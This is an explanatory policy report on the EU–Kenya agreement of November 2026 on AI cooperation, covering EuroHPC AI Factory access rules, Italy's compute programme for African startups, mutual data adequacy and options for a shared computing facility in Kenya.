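# The EU–Kenya agreement of November 2026 on AI cooperation, shared computing and data adequacy

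## What the EU and Kenya agreed in November 2026

On 23 and 24 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the Government of Kenya met in Brussels to discuss digital policy. They agreed to link the companies, universities and public bodies that build and use AI in the EU and Kenya, through partnerships with the EU's "AI Factories". They also agreed to explore an open-access computing facility for Kenyan startups, small firms and research institutes. They recorded that technical talks on data protection had ended positively, so each side can begin the formal steps towards freer transfers of personal data to the other.

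The meeting was a session of the EU–Kenya Digital Dialogue, a regular forum on digital policy that the two sides had launched in Nairobi in March. Afterwards they issued a joint communiqué, which is a political statement and not a treaty, and launched a roadmap for further cooperation. Most of what they agreed on AI is still an intention. The news site iAfrica reported that they announced no funding or timelines for it.

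Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. Providers allot it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processing unit, the usual AI chip. In a press release on the Nairobi AI Forum, Italy's ambassador cited 1.5 million GPU-hours distributed with Cineca, an Italian supercomputing consortium (Embassy of Italy in Nairobi, 2026). That is equivalent to about 171 chips running nonstop for a year. An AI Factory is an EU-backed centre that combines an AI-ready supercomputer with data, training and expert support. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, co-funds the supercomputers and sets rules for the EU's share of their time.

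The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts sending such data abroad. An adequacy decision is a formal finding that another jurisdiction protects personal data well enough to receive it without extra transfer safeguards. Without such a decision, companies often rely on standard contractual clauses, which are ready-made contract terms. Newman (2025) reported in *Kenya nears EU data protection 'adequacy' decision, official says* that the European Commission asks whether a country's rules offer an "essentially equivalent" level of protection, so Kenyan law need not copy the GDPR.

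The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) enforces Kenya's Data Protection Act, 2019. Its *Guidance Note on Cross border Data Transfers* (2026) defines adequacy similarly, except that a data protection authority makes the determination, whereas in the EU the Commission decides. Both definitions matter because the planned arrangement is mutual. Immaculate Kassait, Kenya's Data Commissioner, said in Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement* that Kenya would issue an equivalent decision about the EU.

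Two funding labels also recur. Global Gateway is the EU's strategy for investing in infrastructure overseas. Team Europe means the EU, its member states and their development banks acting together.

### From the first data talks to Brussels

The November meeting drew on two sets of talks run by different offices. The older set concerned personal data. On 7 May 2024 the EU and Kenya announced an adequacy dialogue, which Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya and European Union launched first Adequacy Dialogue on the African continent* describes as the first in Africa. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, identified the negotiators as the ODPC and the Commission's Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers. Newman reported that by November 2025 a senior Commission official was saying Kenya might soon become the first African country with an EU adequacy decision.

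The second set of talks began in March 2026 and covered a much wider range of subjects. On 17 March Stephen Isaboke, Kenya's principal secretary for broadcasting and telecommunication, met Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general at the Commission. They discussed 5G networks, submarine cables, AI-driven misinformation and children's online safety, according to *Kenya, EU hold bilateral talks on 5G, AI, online safety*, a report by Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC. The next day Nikolay and William Kabogo, the cabinet secretary (minister) for information, communication and the digital economy, launched the Digital Dialogue at a business forum in Nairobi.

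The central AI item in the November agreement dates from that forum, eight months earlier. *EU and Kenya launch first Digital Dialogue to deepen technology cooperation* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), mentioned possible partnerships between European AI Factories and Kenyan organisations. It gave as examples deploying AI and data infrastructure, and exchanges between universities, companies and startups.

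On 8 June President William Ruto met Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in Brussels. The EU noted a "positive assessment so far" on data adequacy and said it intended to finish as soon as possible, according to the European Commission's *EU and Kenya strengthen partnership* (2026). The Exchange, a business publication, wrongly reported that Kenya had already become the first African country to obtain an EU adequacy pact. It also described the pact as one of several deals between Kenya and Belgium, although Belgium has no power to grant adequacy.

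The technical talks ended on Monday 16 November, a week before the meeting usually credited with concluding them. Kassait and Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for justice and consumer protection, announced this after meeting in Brussels, where Kassait was also attending the Global Privacy Assembly, an international gathering of data protection regulators. *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath* (McGrath and Kassait, 2026) describes the two sides as advancing "towards" an arrangement, the first of its kind between the EU and an African partner. According to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement*, published on 17 November, both sides acknowledged that their data protection frameworks were growing more alike.

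The dates are easy to confuse. The Commission put the end of the talks under a separate heading in its account of the 23–24 November meeting, and iAfrica then reported it as one of that meeting's results. Both events also involved John Tanui, Kenya's principal secretary for ICT and the digital economy, who witnessed the reading of the joint statement on 16 November and led Kenya's delegation to the Digital Dialogue a week later.

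The week makes no legal difference, but it shows who is responsible for what. The justice officials and the ODPC negotiated adequacy, and the decisions themselves should come from their offices. The Standard described Kassait as the ODPC's outgoing commissioner, so a successor may have to complete the Kenyan side of the work.

### The Digital Dialogue as an institution

The EU holds Digital Dialogues with several partners, including Brazil and Australia, and Kenya was the first African country to get one. The EEAS described the format as a regular exchange on policy, investment in infrastructure and ecosystems, and other digital priorities. Kenya's is part of a broader Strategic Dialogue that has framed its relations with the EU since 2021. The Digital Dialogue's three priority areas at launch were telecommunications networks, AI and electronic government. By November the Commission also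 listed data adequacy and online safety among its subjects, which helps explain why the Dialogue's announcement included a result of the justice officials' talks.

The Dialogue with Kenya is conducted at a lower level than the EU's arrangement with Japan. Virkkunen chaired the May 2026 meeting of the EU–Japan body together with two Japanese ministers and a parliamentary vice-minister, according to the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026). A deputy director-general spoke for the Commission at the launch of the Kenyan Dialogue, and a principal secretary, the senior civil servant of a Kenyan government department, headed Kenya's team in Brussels. Officials at that level can run a programme of work but can rarely commit large new sums on their own authority, and the November wording is about what one would expect from them.

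The Dialogue is also part of a larger EU policy. In June 2025 the Commission and the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs adopted an international digital strategy. The Council of the EU's *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2026) reviewed it a year later. ECDPM, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and Africa, used Kenya as a test case for the strategy. Its researchers argued that the EU needs stronger political dialogue with Kenya, as well as faster and larger financing for digital infrastructure and innovation. The November meeting strengthened the political dialogue, but its AI items have so far led to no measurable progress on financing.

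### The wording, item by item

On 24 November, the European Commission published a summary of the meeting, *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue*, with a link to the joint communiqué. The quotations in the table and the account of who agreed to what come from that summary, not from the communiqué or the roadmap. The two right-hand columns are inferences from its wording, except for adequacy, where the Commission itself named the next step.

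| Commitment | Wording | Next act needed | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between AI ecosystems | "agreed to deepen the links" | An agreement between a named AI Factory and a named Kenyan partner | AI Factories and Kenyan institutions, within EuroHPC's rules |
| AI talent partnership | "agreed to explore" | A proposal with host institutions, places and funding | European Commission, Kenyan government, universities |
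| Shared computing facility | "agreed to explore" | A study of the options, then a decision whether to go ahead | European Commission, Kenyan government and any funder |
| Technical adequacy talks | "positively concluding" | None | Nobody; the talks are over |
| EU adequacy decision on Kenya | "will now initiate the respective formal processes" | Formal adoption | European Commission |
| Kenyan adequacy decision on the EU | The same sentence covers both | Formal adoption | Kenyan authorities, probably with the ODPC in the lead |
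| Aerial fibre | "is set to expand aerial fibre" | Financing, procurement and choice of sites | Team Europe funders and Kenyan government |
| Digital identity and public infrastructure | "agreed to strengthen technical work" | A choice of specific uses | Officials on both sides |
| Online safety | "agreed to intensify technical exchanges" | Further meetings | Officials on both sides |
| Business matchmaking | "launched" | First contacts between firms | The two organisations that run it |

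The wording on AI is fairly weak, and its strongest verb is "deepen". The Commission named two fields of use, language diversity and agriculture, but no AI Factory, Kenyan partner or project. Still, the two sides had agreed by November to pursue such partnerships, whereas in March the EEAS had written only that the Nairobi forum "opened the door" to them.

"Explore" commits the EU and Kenya to much less. They could study the shared computing facility for a year, decide against it, and still have done what they agreed to do. The same is true of the talent partnership. A hurried reader could miss this because the European Commission put both items under the heading "Kenya and EU connect AI ecosystems through AI Factories", whose present tense suggests that the work is already under way.

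It is also unclear what the facility would be. Its stated purpose is to bring compute capacity to Kenyan users. A new data centre outside Nairobi would serve that purpose, as would reserved hours on a machine in Europe that Kenyan teams use over the internet. The term "open-access" is equally vague. It might mean free of charge, open to any applicant who meets published criteria, or merely not reserved for one university.

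The EU and Kenya have concluded their adequacy talks, but neither side has adopted a decision. Musoba (2026), in *Kenya and EU Advance Data-Transfer Pact*, warned that companies cannot yet treat the negotiations as a completed arrangement. For example, a Nairobi call centre that handles customer records for a German retailer under standard contractual clauses still needed those clauses on 25 November, as it had on 22 November.

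The fibre plan is the only item with figures. According to the Commission's summary, aerial fibre, which is cable strung overhead, will bring internet to 3,000 schools, health centres and digital hubs. Musoba, citing the Kenyan site TechTrendsKE, added two figures that are not in the summary, 3,000 kilometres of fibre and Wi-Fi for 400 remote communities. The 3,000 kilometres and the 3,000 sites are separate figures. The Commission had already announced high-speed connections for over 3,000 sites in June, after Ruto's visit. The Commission wrote only that both sides "spoke more widely" about submarine cables, satellites, "sovereign data centres" and cloud infrastructure.

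The remaining items have little to do with AI. Kenya and the EU will work on digital public infrastructure, which CADE's *EU and Kenya expand digital partnership with connectivity and data investments* defined as shared systems such as digital identity, payments and data exchange. They will draw on the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app for storing and sharing credentials. In *Kenya, EU pursue digital ID interoperability under new DPI collaboration*, the trade publication Biometric Update saw a pattern in which the EU seeks compatible systems without requiring partners to adopt its own. The two sides also promised more technical exchanges on online safety, mainly about protecting minors. The EU Digital SME Alliance and the Digital Transformation Centre Kenya started a matchmaking scheme for small firms. European backers are involved in the Centre, and ITWeb Africa's *Kenya, EU deepen digital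 collaboration* reported that Kenyan officials discussed its second phase with a delegation from the EU, the German embassy and the development agencies GIZ and EstDev.

### What the communiqué binds the parties to

A joint communiqué records what governments say they have done and intend to do. In the *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* case of 1978, the International Court of Justice held that a joint communiqué can be a binding agreement, depending on its terms and the circumstances in which the parties drew it up. The wording in the Commission's summary suggests that this one is not binding. "Explore", "deepen" and "intensify" set no result that a court could order and no date by which either side must act, so a Kenyan startup cannot use them to claim computing time.

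The remaining pressure to follow through is political. The two sides expect to meet again, and at the next Dialogue either can ask the other what it has done about an item. Having nothing to report would be embarrassing, which matters somewhat to governments that want a long relationship, though probably more when they have promised to adopt something than when they have promised to look into it.

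Kenya and the EU have gone from communiqué to binding law before, in a little over a year. When they finished negotiating their trade treaty in June 2023, they issued a statement, the EEAS's *EU-Kenya Joint Communiqué on the Economic Partnership Agreement (EPA)*, which changed no tariffs. They signed the treaty on 18 December 2023 and the European Parliament consented on 29 February 2024, according to the Commission press release in CDE Almería's *EU and Kenya strengthen partnership*. The treaty would then take effect on the first day of the second month after the parties notified each other that they had completed their internal procedures (IEU Monitoring, 2024). It entered into force in July 2024, according to KBC's *Kenya calls for action-oriented Africa-EU partnership*.

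The earlier stages had taken longer. The treaty put into effect, between Kenya and the EU alone, terms that the EU had agreed with the whole East African Community in 2014. Kenya signed and ratified the regional version in September 2016, but no version was in force until 2024. It may therefore take one year or ten for a negotiated agreement to take effect.

The comparison with 2023 only partly fits adequacy, which requires two separate decisions rather than a jointly ratified treaty. It fits the AI items even less, because in 2023 it was clear which document the parties would sign next. The Commission has not indicated whether the binding document for the shared computing facility would be a grant agreement, a loan, a hosting contract or something else.

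The roadmap does not obviously fill that gap. Biometric Update described it as covering digital public infrastructure, AI, data protection, online safety and digital trade, while iAfrica called it a roadmap of priority areas. Both describe a list of subjects. A list can help officials organise their work, but if it has no dates, outsiders cannot tell whether the work is late.

### What the two sides did not announce

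For the shared computing facility, the public announcement left out nearly everything a prospective user or funder would want to know:

- The site. Williams (2026), in *EU and Kenya launch digital roadmap and move towards data adequacy*, reported that the joint text gives no location.
- The operator, which could be a ministry, a university, a company or an existing European centre.
- The budget, and who would pay it.
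- Any date, whether for opening the facility or just for finishing the exploration.
- The access rules. Williams noted that nothing explains how Kenyan firms and researchers would get priority.
- The size, in chips or in GPU-hours.

A date for ending the exploration would be the easiest of these to supply, and arguably the most useful. Choosing a site or an operator requires study, and a budget requires a funder, but the officials who met in Brussels need only agree on a deadline. Until they do, the facility can stay under exploration indefinitely without anyone breaking a commitment.

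The Commission did not say how many places the talent partnership would have, or whether it would offer degrees, fellowships or short courses. It named the next step towards adequacy but gave no target date. Williams also asked whether the adequacy decisions would come with regular reviews or conditions, and who would oversee complaints and audits once more data flows between Kenya and the EU.

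## Giving Kenyan developers access to European AI Factories

Under EuroHPC's published rules, organisations in Kenya cannot apply for the EU's share of computing time at AI Factories, and nothing the two sides announced in November changes that. Kenyan teams could still get time from an individual EU country or by working with a European partner. Italy has already given African startups time on a supercomputer in Bologna, probably from its own national share.

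### How an AI Factory works

A national computing centre usually hosts a Factory's supercomputer, and EuroHPC and the host country share the cost. Developers log in over the internet, so a team in Nairobi could use the machine from its office. They upload their data and code and put a job in a queue. The machine runs the job when enough chips are free, and the developers download the result, such as a trained model.

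Support services matter nearly as much as the chips for newcomers. Code that runs well on one or two rented chips often runs badly on hundreds, and a beginner can use up a small allocation on failed runs. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) lists data facilities, programming facilities, training and a "one-stop shop" among a Factory's components. Factories also specialise by industry, and EuroHPC's chosen sectors include agriculture and food, which suits one of the two uses the EU and Kenya named in November.

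The machines vary a lot in size. EuroHPC expected the largest Factories to have around 25,000 advanced AI processors each. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), it estimated in July 2026 that JUPITER, the German machine it treats as the most powerful, had the capacity of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The network has grown quickly. EuroHPC counted 13 Factories in June 2025. A year later, EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) listed 19 Factories in 16 European countries, 13 "Antennas" and €2.6 billion of investment.

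An Antenna is a smaller centre, normally in another country, that gives local developers support and remote access to a partner Factory's supercomputer. EuroHPC is also paying for the centres to work together. EuroHPC JU's *Cooperation of Artificial Intelligence Factories and Factories Antennas* includes user support, training, staff exchanges and knowledge transfer between sites. Most of these activities do not require a supercomputer nearby, so a Kenyan university could take part in something similar if a Factory agreed.

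### Applying for computing time

A startup in Tunis can apply to EuroHPC, because EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list Tunisia as an eligible country. It would choose one of three access modes for industry, depending on how much computing it needs.

If the founders had never used a supercomputer, they would probably start with Playground. They would submit a short application for a small allocation on one machine for one, two or three months. Under EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), staff take applications in order of arrival and spend at most two working days checking only whether the applicant is eligible and the project is technically feasible. The host Factory helps new users get started.

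Once the startup had some experience and a model that needed more training, it could move on to Fast Lane. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months on a first-come, first-served basis, with approval within four working days. The full allocation equals about 23 chips running continuously for three months, which is plenty for adapting an existing language model to a new language but far too little for training a leading model from scratch.

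Requests for more than 50,000 GPU-hours fall under Large Scale access, which EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* limits to one year. At this level, the startup would have to compete. EuroHPC collects applications at two cut-off dates a month, and a panel of experts evaluates them. Winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, an EU fund for new companies, skip the evaluation and get priority.

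Small firms pay nothing in any of the three modes if they use the time for innovation. In return they must acknowledge EuroHPC in related publications, help with its publicity events and write a report when the allocation ends.

The EU and Kenya also want to help research institutes, which would apply through a separate call for AI in science and for EU-funded projects. Outside experts review each proposal for excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. Successful teams receive six months of access, starting no more than a month after the cut-off date, according to EuroHPC JU.

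According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, EuroHPC manages 35% of the computing time on its smaller class of supercomputer and up to 50% on a larger class. It can give up to 30% of that share to industry and up to 25% to AI for science. On a machine where EuroHPC manages half the time, industrial users could therefore receive at most 15% of the total. Any new group of applicants would draw on the same 15%, which may make member states reluctant to widen eligibility.

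### Why Kenya is not eligible

EuroHPC gives the EU's share of time on supercomputers bought after 2020 to applicants in an EU member state or in a country associated with Horizon Europe, which funds research, or Digital Europe, which funds the deployment of digital technology. An associated country has an agreement with the EU, and normally pays into the programme, so that its organisations can take part on much the same terms as those in the EU. For older machines, it is enough for the applicant's country to be associated with Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe, or to be one of EuroHPC's participating states.

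Kenya meets none of these conditions. It is not on the FAQs' list of 44 countries and territories, which covers the older machines. In July 2026 it was also missing from a longer list of countries whose companies could bid to build "gigafactories", the much larger centres that the EU plans next. That list included three African countries, Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia. According to EuroHPC's June presentation, every country associated with Horizon Europe or Digital Europe would be eligible to bid, so Kenya's absence suggests it had neither status.

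Access to the EU's share depends on where an organisation is, not on anyone's nationality. A Kenyan engineer can use it if she works for a startup in Berlin, but not if she works for one in Mombasa. A Kenyan company might qualify by opening a real office in the EU, but few small firms could justify the cost just to get free computing, and those that did would be moving some of their work out of Kenya.

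There is no clear sign that EuroHPC prepared an exception for Kenya before the November meeting. Its *Documents* page listed Governing Board decisions dated 17 and 18 November on budgets, tenders and project selection, but none had a title about changing access policy.

### The routes that remain

The table compares several ways to connect Kenyan developers with AI Factories, some of which involve no computing time. Its entries on Kenya are inferences from the general rules, since neither the Commission nor EuroHPC has published a procedure for Kenyan applicants.

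| Route | What it needs | Who can grant it | Computing time for Kenyan teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host country's national share | Spare hours and a government willing to give them away | The host government and its computing centre | Yes |
| Project with a European lead | An eligible partner who applies and takes responsibility | EuroHPC, through its ordinary calls | Yes, through the partner |
| Association with an EU programme | An agreement and probably a Kenyan payment | The EU and Kenya | Yes, on the same terms as other associated countries |
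| Change in the access rules | A new access policy and perhaps an amended regulation | EuroHPC's Governing Board, and perhaps the Council | Yes, if the change covers Kenya |
| Antenna | Probably EuroHPC membership, plus funding | EuroHPC's Governing Board | Yes, at the partner Factory |
| Gigafactory cooperation agreement | A separate agreement with EuroHPC | EuroHPC and Kenya | Possibly, but probably for a fee |
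| Training and data services | An agreement with a Kenyan institution | The Factory itself | No |

The national share is probably the quickest way for Kenyan developers to get real computing time. A host country decides how to use the hours that do not belong to the EU, so one willing government could act without waiting for the other member states. But it would have to take the hours from its own researchers and companies, and a later government could end the arrangement.

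Such a government should give the hours to Kenyan users directly rather than through EuroHPC. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which amended EuroHPC's founding law in January, allows member states to hand some of their national time to EuroHPC, mainly for startups and small firms. But that time then becomes EU time, and the eligibility rule would presumably apply to it.

Kenyan developers could work through a European partner without any new rule. Under the European Commission's *HORIZON General annexes 2026 2027* (2026), organisations from any country can join a Horizon Europe project, even if their country is not associated with the programme. For example, a Kenyan university could join a project on crop disease, and the project's European lead could then apply for computing time. EuroHPC gives priority to applications from EU-funded research projects and passes them without further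 evaluation.

Winning the Horizon Europe grant is the hard part. Roughly one in four Australian applications succeeded, according to The Brussels Times' *Australia gains full funding access to EU's Horizon Europe programme from 2027* (2026), and Australia has a large and well-funded university system. A Kenyan startup could also get access much faster by finding a European company to apply for Playground or Fast Lane. In either case, the European partner holds the allocation. Unless the partners have agreed who gets accounts on the machine, who sets priorities and who owns the trained model, the Kenyan team may end up supplying data and local knowledge for someone else's product.

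Association with the EU's research programme would solve the problem more thoroughly, though not soon. Australian organisations had joined 239 Horizon Europe projects without association, usually at their own expense. From January 2027 a transitional arrangement lets them take part in Pillar II, which covers global challenges and industry, as organisations from an associated country. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, so it would make more sense for Kenya to seek association with its successor. Tunisia's place on the EuroHPC list shows that an African country can qualify. The cost would be hard to justify for computing alone, but association would also let Kenyan universities lead projects and let Kenya apply to join EuroHPC. The regulation allows only EU member states and associated countries to apply, and they must explain how their national supercomputing strategy fits EuroHPC's aims.

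The EU could instead change the access rules. EuroHPC's Governing Board, which consists of the Commission, the participating states and three private members, adopts the access policy. But EuroHPC says the eligibility rule comes from both that policy and the regulation behind it, so a vote of the Board might not be enough. Amending the regulation requires a proposal from the Commission, an opinion from the European Parliament and a decision by the Council. The Council adopted the January 2026 amendment about nine months after the Commission published its AI plan in April 2025, even though the project was a top EU priority. A small quota for partner countries, such as 1% of the EU's share, would be easier to defend than full eligibility, but nobody has publicly proposed one.

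An Antenna in Nairobi would face the same obstacle. EuroHPC announced its 13 Antennas in October 2025, seven in EU member states and one each in Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. All six of these non-EU countries are on the list that leaves out Kenya. The EU and Kenya could still call a smaller arrangement an "antenna" and use it for training and technical support. Anyone assessing it would need to check whether it included computing time on the partner's machine.

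Gigafactories offer Kenyan developers a different possible route to computing power, because private investors will pay for most of them and will need customers. Each must eventually have at least 75,000 advanced chips. The regulation provides for cooperation agreements in which EuroHPC and a non-EU country decide who may use the gigafactories, and EuroHPC's June presentation included Digital Dialogues among the relevant agreements. Kenya's Digital Dialogue dates from March, but Kenya was not on the July list of eligible countries. EuroHPC warned that the list could change before bidding closed, so Kenyan officials could ask the Commission whether the Digital Dialogue makes Kenya eligible.

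Even if Kenyan developers were given access to the gigafactories, they might have to wait until mid-2028 for some of them to open. EuroHPC expected to sign contracts five or six months after launching the call, and winning bidders then have up to 18 months to get ready. The regulation also directs the EU's share of computing time to users in member states and associated countries, so a Kenyan startup would probably have to buy time like any other commercial customer, and pass a security screening if officials thought its use of the machine raised concerns.

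That leaves training, advice and access to datasets, which a Factory could offer to Kenyans next month if it had the staff. The exchanges that the EEAS suggested in March would fit here. Kenyan engineers who had spent a few weeks at a Factory would write better applications and waste fewer computing hours later. But exchanges would also be the easiest way for both sides to report deeper links between their ecosystems without any Kenyan team having run a job on a European supercomputer. A sensible first agreement would therefore combine the training with a modest number of hours from the host country's national share.

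### Italy's AI Hub as a precedent

Italy and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) have already run a programme of this kind through the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which they launched in Rome in June 2025 with the endorsement of the G7, a group of rich democracies. The Hub is part of the Mattei Plan, Italy's policy for investment and cooperation in Africa. Its first large project was the Compute Accelerator, a six-month programme that gave African ventures computing resources, technical mentoring and contacts with possible partners.

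Applications opened on the day of the launch and closed on 15 August 2025. Startups and research-led teams from 14 priority countries, including Kenya, could apply, according to Shega's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Opens for African AI Innovators*. NextBillion's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* described two tracks. "Compute Ready" had 20 places for ventures that already had a market and needed computing immediately, and "Compute Curious" had 100 places for promising earlier-stage ventures.

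More than 300 ventures applied, and the organisers chose 120, according to The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 120 African startups keys to AI revolution*. That matches the number of places on offer. UNDP gave the number as 130 in both February and June 2026, without explaining the difference. The organisers had planned to run the programme from October 2025 to March 2026, but it started late, and The Standard gave the dates as November to April.

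Sources differ on who supplied the programme's best-known figure, 1.5 million GPU-hours. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) attributed the hours to the Hub and Cineca, and Italy's ambassador mentioned credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft as additional. However, the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *Datapoints and Web stats Nairobi AI Forum* (2026) described an allocation of 1.5 million hours through Cineca, AWS and Microsoft together, as did The Standard. If so, Cineca may have supplied only part of the total. The difference matters for the EU and Kenya because they can learn nothing about access to European supercomputers from American companies' cloud credits.

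Whichever account is right, 1.5 million GPU-hours is generous for the startups but small for a supercomputer. It averages about 11,500 hours for each of 130 ventures, less than a quarter of the 50,000 a European startup can get through Fast Lane. Cineca's main machine, Leonardo, has nearly 14,000 GPUs, so even if it supplied all the hours, they would take little more than 1% of its yearly capacity. Egypt Innovate's *AI Startups* reports that the organisers expected Africa to need over 7 million GPU-hours in the following three years, although that forecast appeared in a call for applications and was partly advertising.

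Neither UNDP nor the ambassador specified whose share of Leonardo the startups used, but it was most likely Italy's. EuroHPC co-funded Leonardo and controls up to half of its time, yet Tunisia is the only one of the programme's 14 priority countries on EuroHPC's list for the older machines. An Italian ministry also co-leads the Hub, and Italy can use its national share for its own foreign policy. If the startups did use Italy's share, the programme shows that the national route works and that Italy and UNDP got African users onto the machine less than a year after opening applications.

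It is also uncertain how many hours the startups used. In February, when the programme had about two months left, the ambassador spoke of hours "distributed". By June, the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) listed 1.5 million GPU-hours "deployed", along with more than $3 million of compute and 18 countries. Neither word necessarily means that the startups used the hours. Startups often leave part of a free allocation unused, especially when they are new to the equipment, and most of the places in this programme went to ventures that the organisers considered not quite ready.

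The results so far are encouraging but limited. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) reported that the 130 startups had used GPUs on Leonardo and cloud services. One of them, Crane AI Labs, ran a model on Leonardo that processed Luganda, a language of Uganda. According to UNDP, it was the first African company in the language field to run a model on a European supercomputer. This work is close to what the EU and Kenya mean by using AI for language diversity.

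African ventures also signed seven partnerships at an event in Bologna in June 2026. Fondazione Edmund Mach, an Italian agricultural institute, agreed to help validate the models of DeepLeaf, which detects crop diseases. Chestify AI Labs, another participant, has screened nearly 50,000 patients with its chest X-ray software, but UNDP did not attribute that number to the programme. UNDP also did not break down the hours or the results by country, so it is unclear how much Kenyan companies gained.

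In September 2026 Italy made a further pledge of 10 billion Kenyan shillings for AI infrastructure in 14 African countries, with Kenya in a leading role, according to Capital FM, which cited Kenya's foreign ministry. An even split would give each country about 714 million shillings. The ministry did not say how Italy would divide the money, or whether "infrastructure" meant machines in Africa, which would be separate from access to AI Factories. The pledge is Italy's own and predates the November agreement, but officials may be tempted to count it as progress on that agreement too.

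### Naming a Factory and a Kenyan partner

The European Commission left the choice of a Factory and a Kenyan partner open in November. IT4LIA, the Italian AI Factory in Bologna, is an obvious candidate because Cineca already has African users there and agriculture is one of IT4LIA's specialities. This suggestion is a guess based on the Hub's record, and a Factory in another country might offer more computing hours or have more expertise in speech technology.

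Choosing the Kenyan partner may take longer. A university could employ support staff and keep them after the first grant ended, but startups might find it slow to deal with. A startup incubator would know the companies but probably have nobody who can run jobs on a supercomputer. A ministry could speak for the whole country, though its priorities might change with the minister. A university and an incubator could share the role, with the university providing technical support and the incubator finding the companies.

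The agreement between them should state how many GPU-hours Kenyan teams will get, from whose share and until when. It should also state who can hold an account, since teams can't use their hours if the computing centre's rules exclude people who work outside the EU. It should name who has checked that the teams may lawfully send their data to Europe. For example, 20 Kenyan teams with 12,500 hours each would need 250,000 GPU-hours, the same as five full Fast Lane allocations. A host country could supply that as a pilot without much inconvenience to its own users.

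The simplest test of the partnership is how many GPU-hours teams in Kenya have used, which any supercomputing centre can read from its accounting system. The two sides should publish this figure alongside the number of hours they offered. If they offered 250,000 and the teams used 40,000, the likely remedy would be more training and better internet connections, and a larger allocation would achieve little.

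## Choosing, sizing and costing a shared computing facility

The EU and Kenya agreed to explore a shared computing facility but have not chosen its form. It could be reserved time on machines in Europe, chips in a Kenyan data centre, or commercial cloud credits that a public body buys and distributes. The two sides would do best to start with borrowed or rented time, and to buy chips only after Kenyan teams have shown that they can keep them busy. By a rough estimate, a 64-chip facility in Nairobi would cost about $4.50 per GPU-hour if it were in use 70% of the time, and more than $10 at 30%.

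### Three forms compared

The entries in this table are judgements, since neither side has published a design.

| | Reserved European time | Chips in a Kenyan data centre | Commercial cloud credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of start | Months, once a host country agrees | About a year in an existing building, longer in a new one | Weeks |
| Cost | Low for Kenya, because the host country gives up the hours | High at the start, and most running costs continue when the chips are idle | Proportional to use |
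| Control over data | Data leave Kenya | Data can stay in Kenya | Depends on where the provider's machines are |
| Network delay | Small, but uploads can be slow | Smallest | Varies with the provider's location |
| Local skills | Kenyans learn to use large machines | Kenyans learn to use and run them | Kenyans learn one company's tools |
| Dependence on suppliers | One European government | The chipmaker and the data centre's owner | The cloud company |

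The choice of facility depends largely on whether developers want to train models or run them for the public. A training job can wait in a queue overnight, but a farmer who asks a voice assistant about a maize disease needs an answer within seconds, at any hour. A European supercomputer that runs jobs in batches is poorly suited to hosting such a service, and local chips or a commercial cloud would be better.

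Distance alone is a minor problem. Bologna is about 5,700 kilometres from Nairobi and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 57 milliseconds to go there and back. Real cables follow longer routes, but a large model usually takes longer to generate its answer than the signal takes to travel. Uploading the training data is a bigger problem. A terabyte of recorded speech takes about 22 hours to upload at a steady 100 megabits per second. Kenya has several international routes, with seven working submarine cables and two more due in 2026 and 2027, according to w.media's *EU commits investment worth US$ 116.7 million into digital infrastructure in Kenya*.

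Chips in Nairobi would let a hospital or ministry train a model without sending its records abroad. But keeping data in Kenya doesn't determine who controls them. Ziaad Suleman, who runs the South African business of the pan-African technology company Cassava Technologies, told Bannier in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* that customers would always own their data. That promise offers limited protection, because whoever administers a machine can usually access the data on it. The contract for any of the three forms should state who holds administrator accounts and encryption keys.

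Kenyans would learn to run such a machine, as well as use it, only if the chips were in Kenya. Staff would have to replace failed parts, manage the queue and keep the software current, and people who have done this for 64 chips can later do it for 600. Kenya may have more engineers looking for work than it did a few months ago. Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations*, wrote that Microsoft told its staff of the closure on 12 October. The closure is also a reminder that a foreign supplier can withdraw its local team whenever its plans change.

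Dependence is most obvious with cloud credits. Cloud companies give away computing time partly to win customers, and a startup that has built its product on one company's tools may find it expensive to move when the credits run out. A public buyer could reduce the problem by using at least two providers and asking teams to keep their models in formats that other providers can run. Installing chips in Kenya would leave the facility dependent on Nvidia or one of its few competitors for hardware and software. Access to computing time in Europe would depend on the goodwill of one host government.

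The forms can also be combined, as in Italy's Compute Accelerator. A Kenyan facility could use European machines for training and keep a few local chips for sensitive data and public services.

### What Kenya already has

Kenya has 19 operational data centres, the most in East Africa, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres*. Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, counted only two AI-capable centres in Kenya, compared with five in South Africa.

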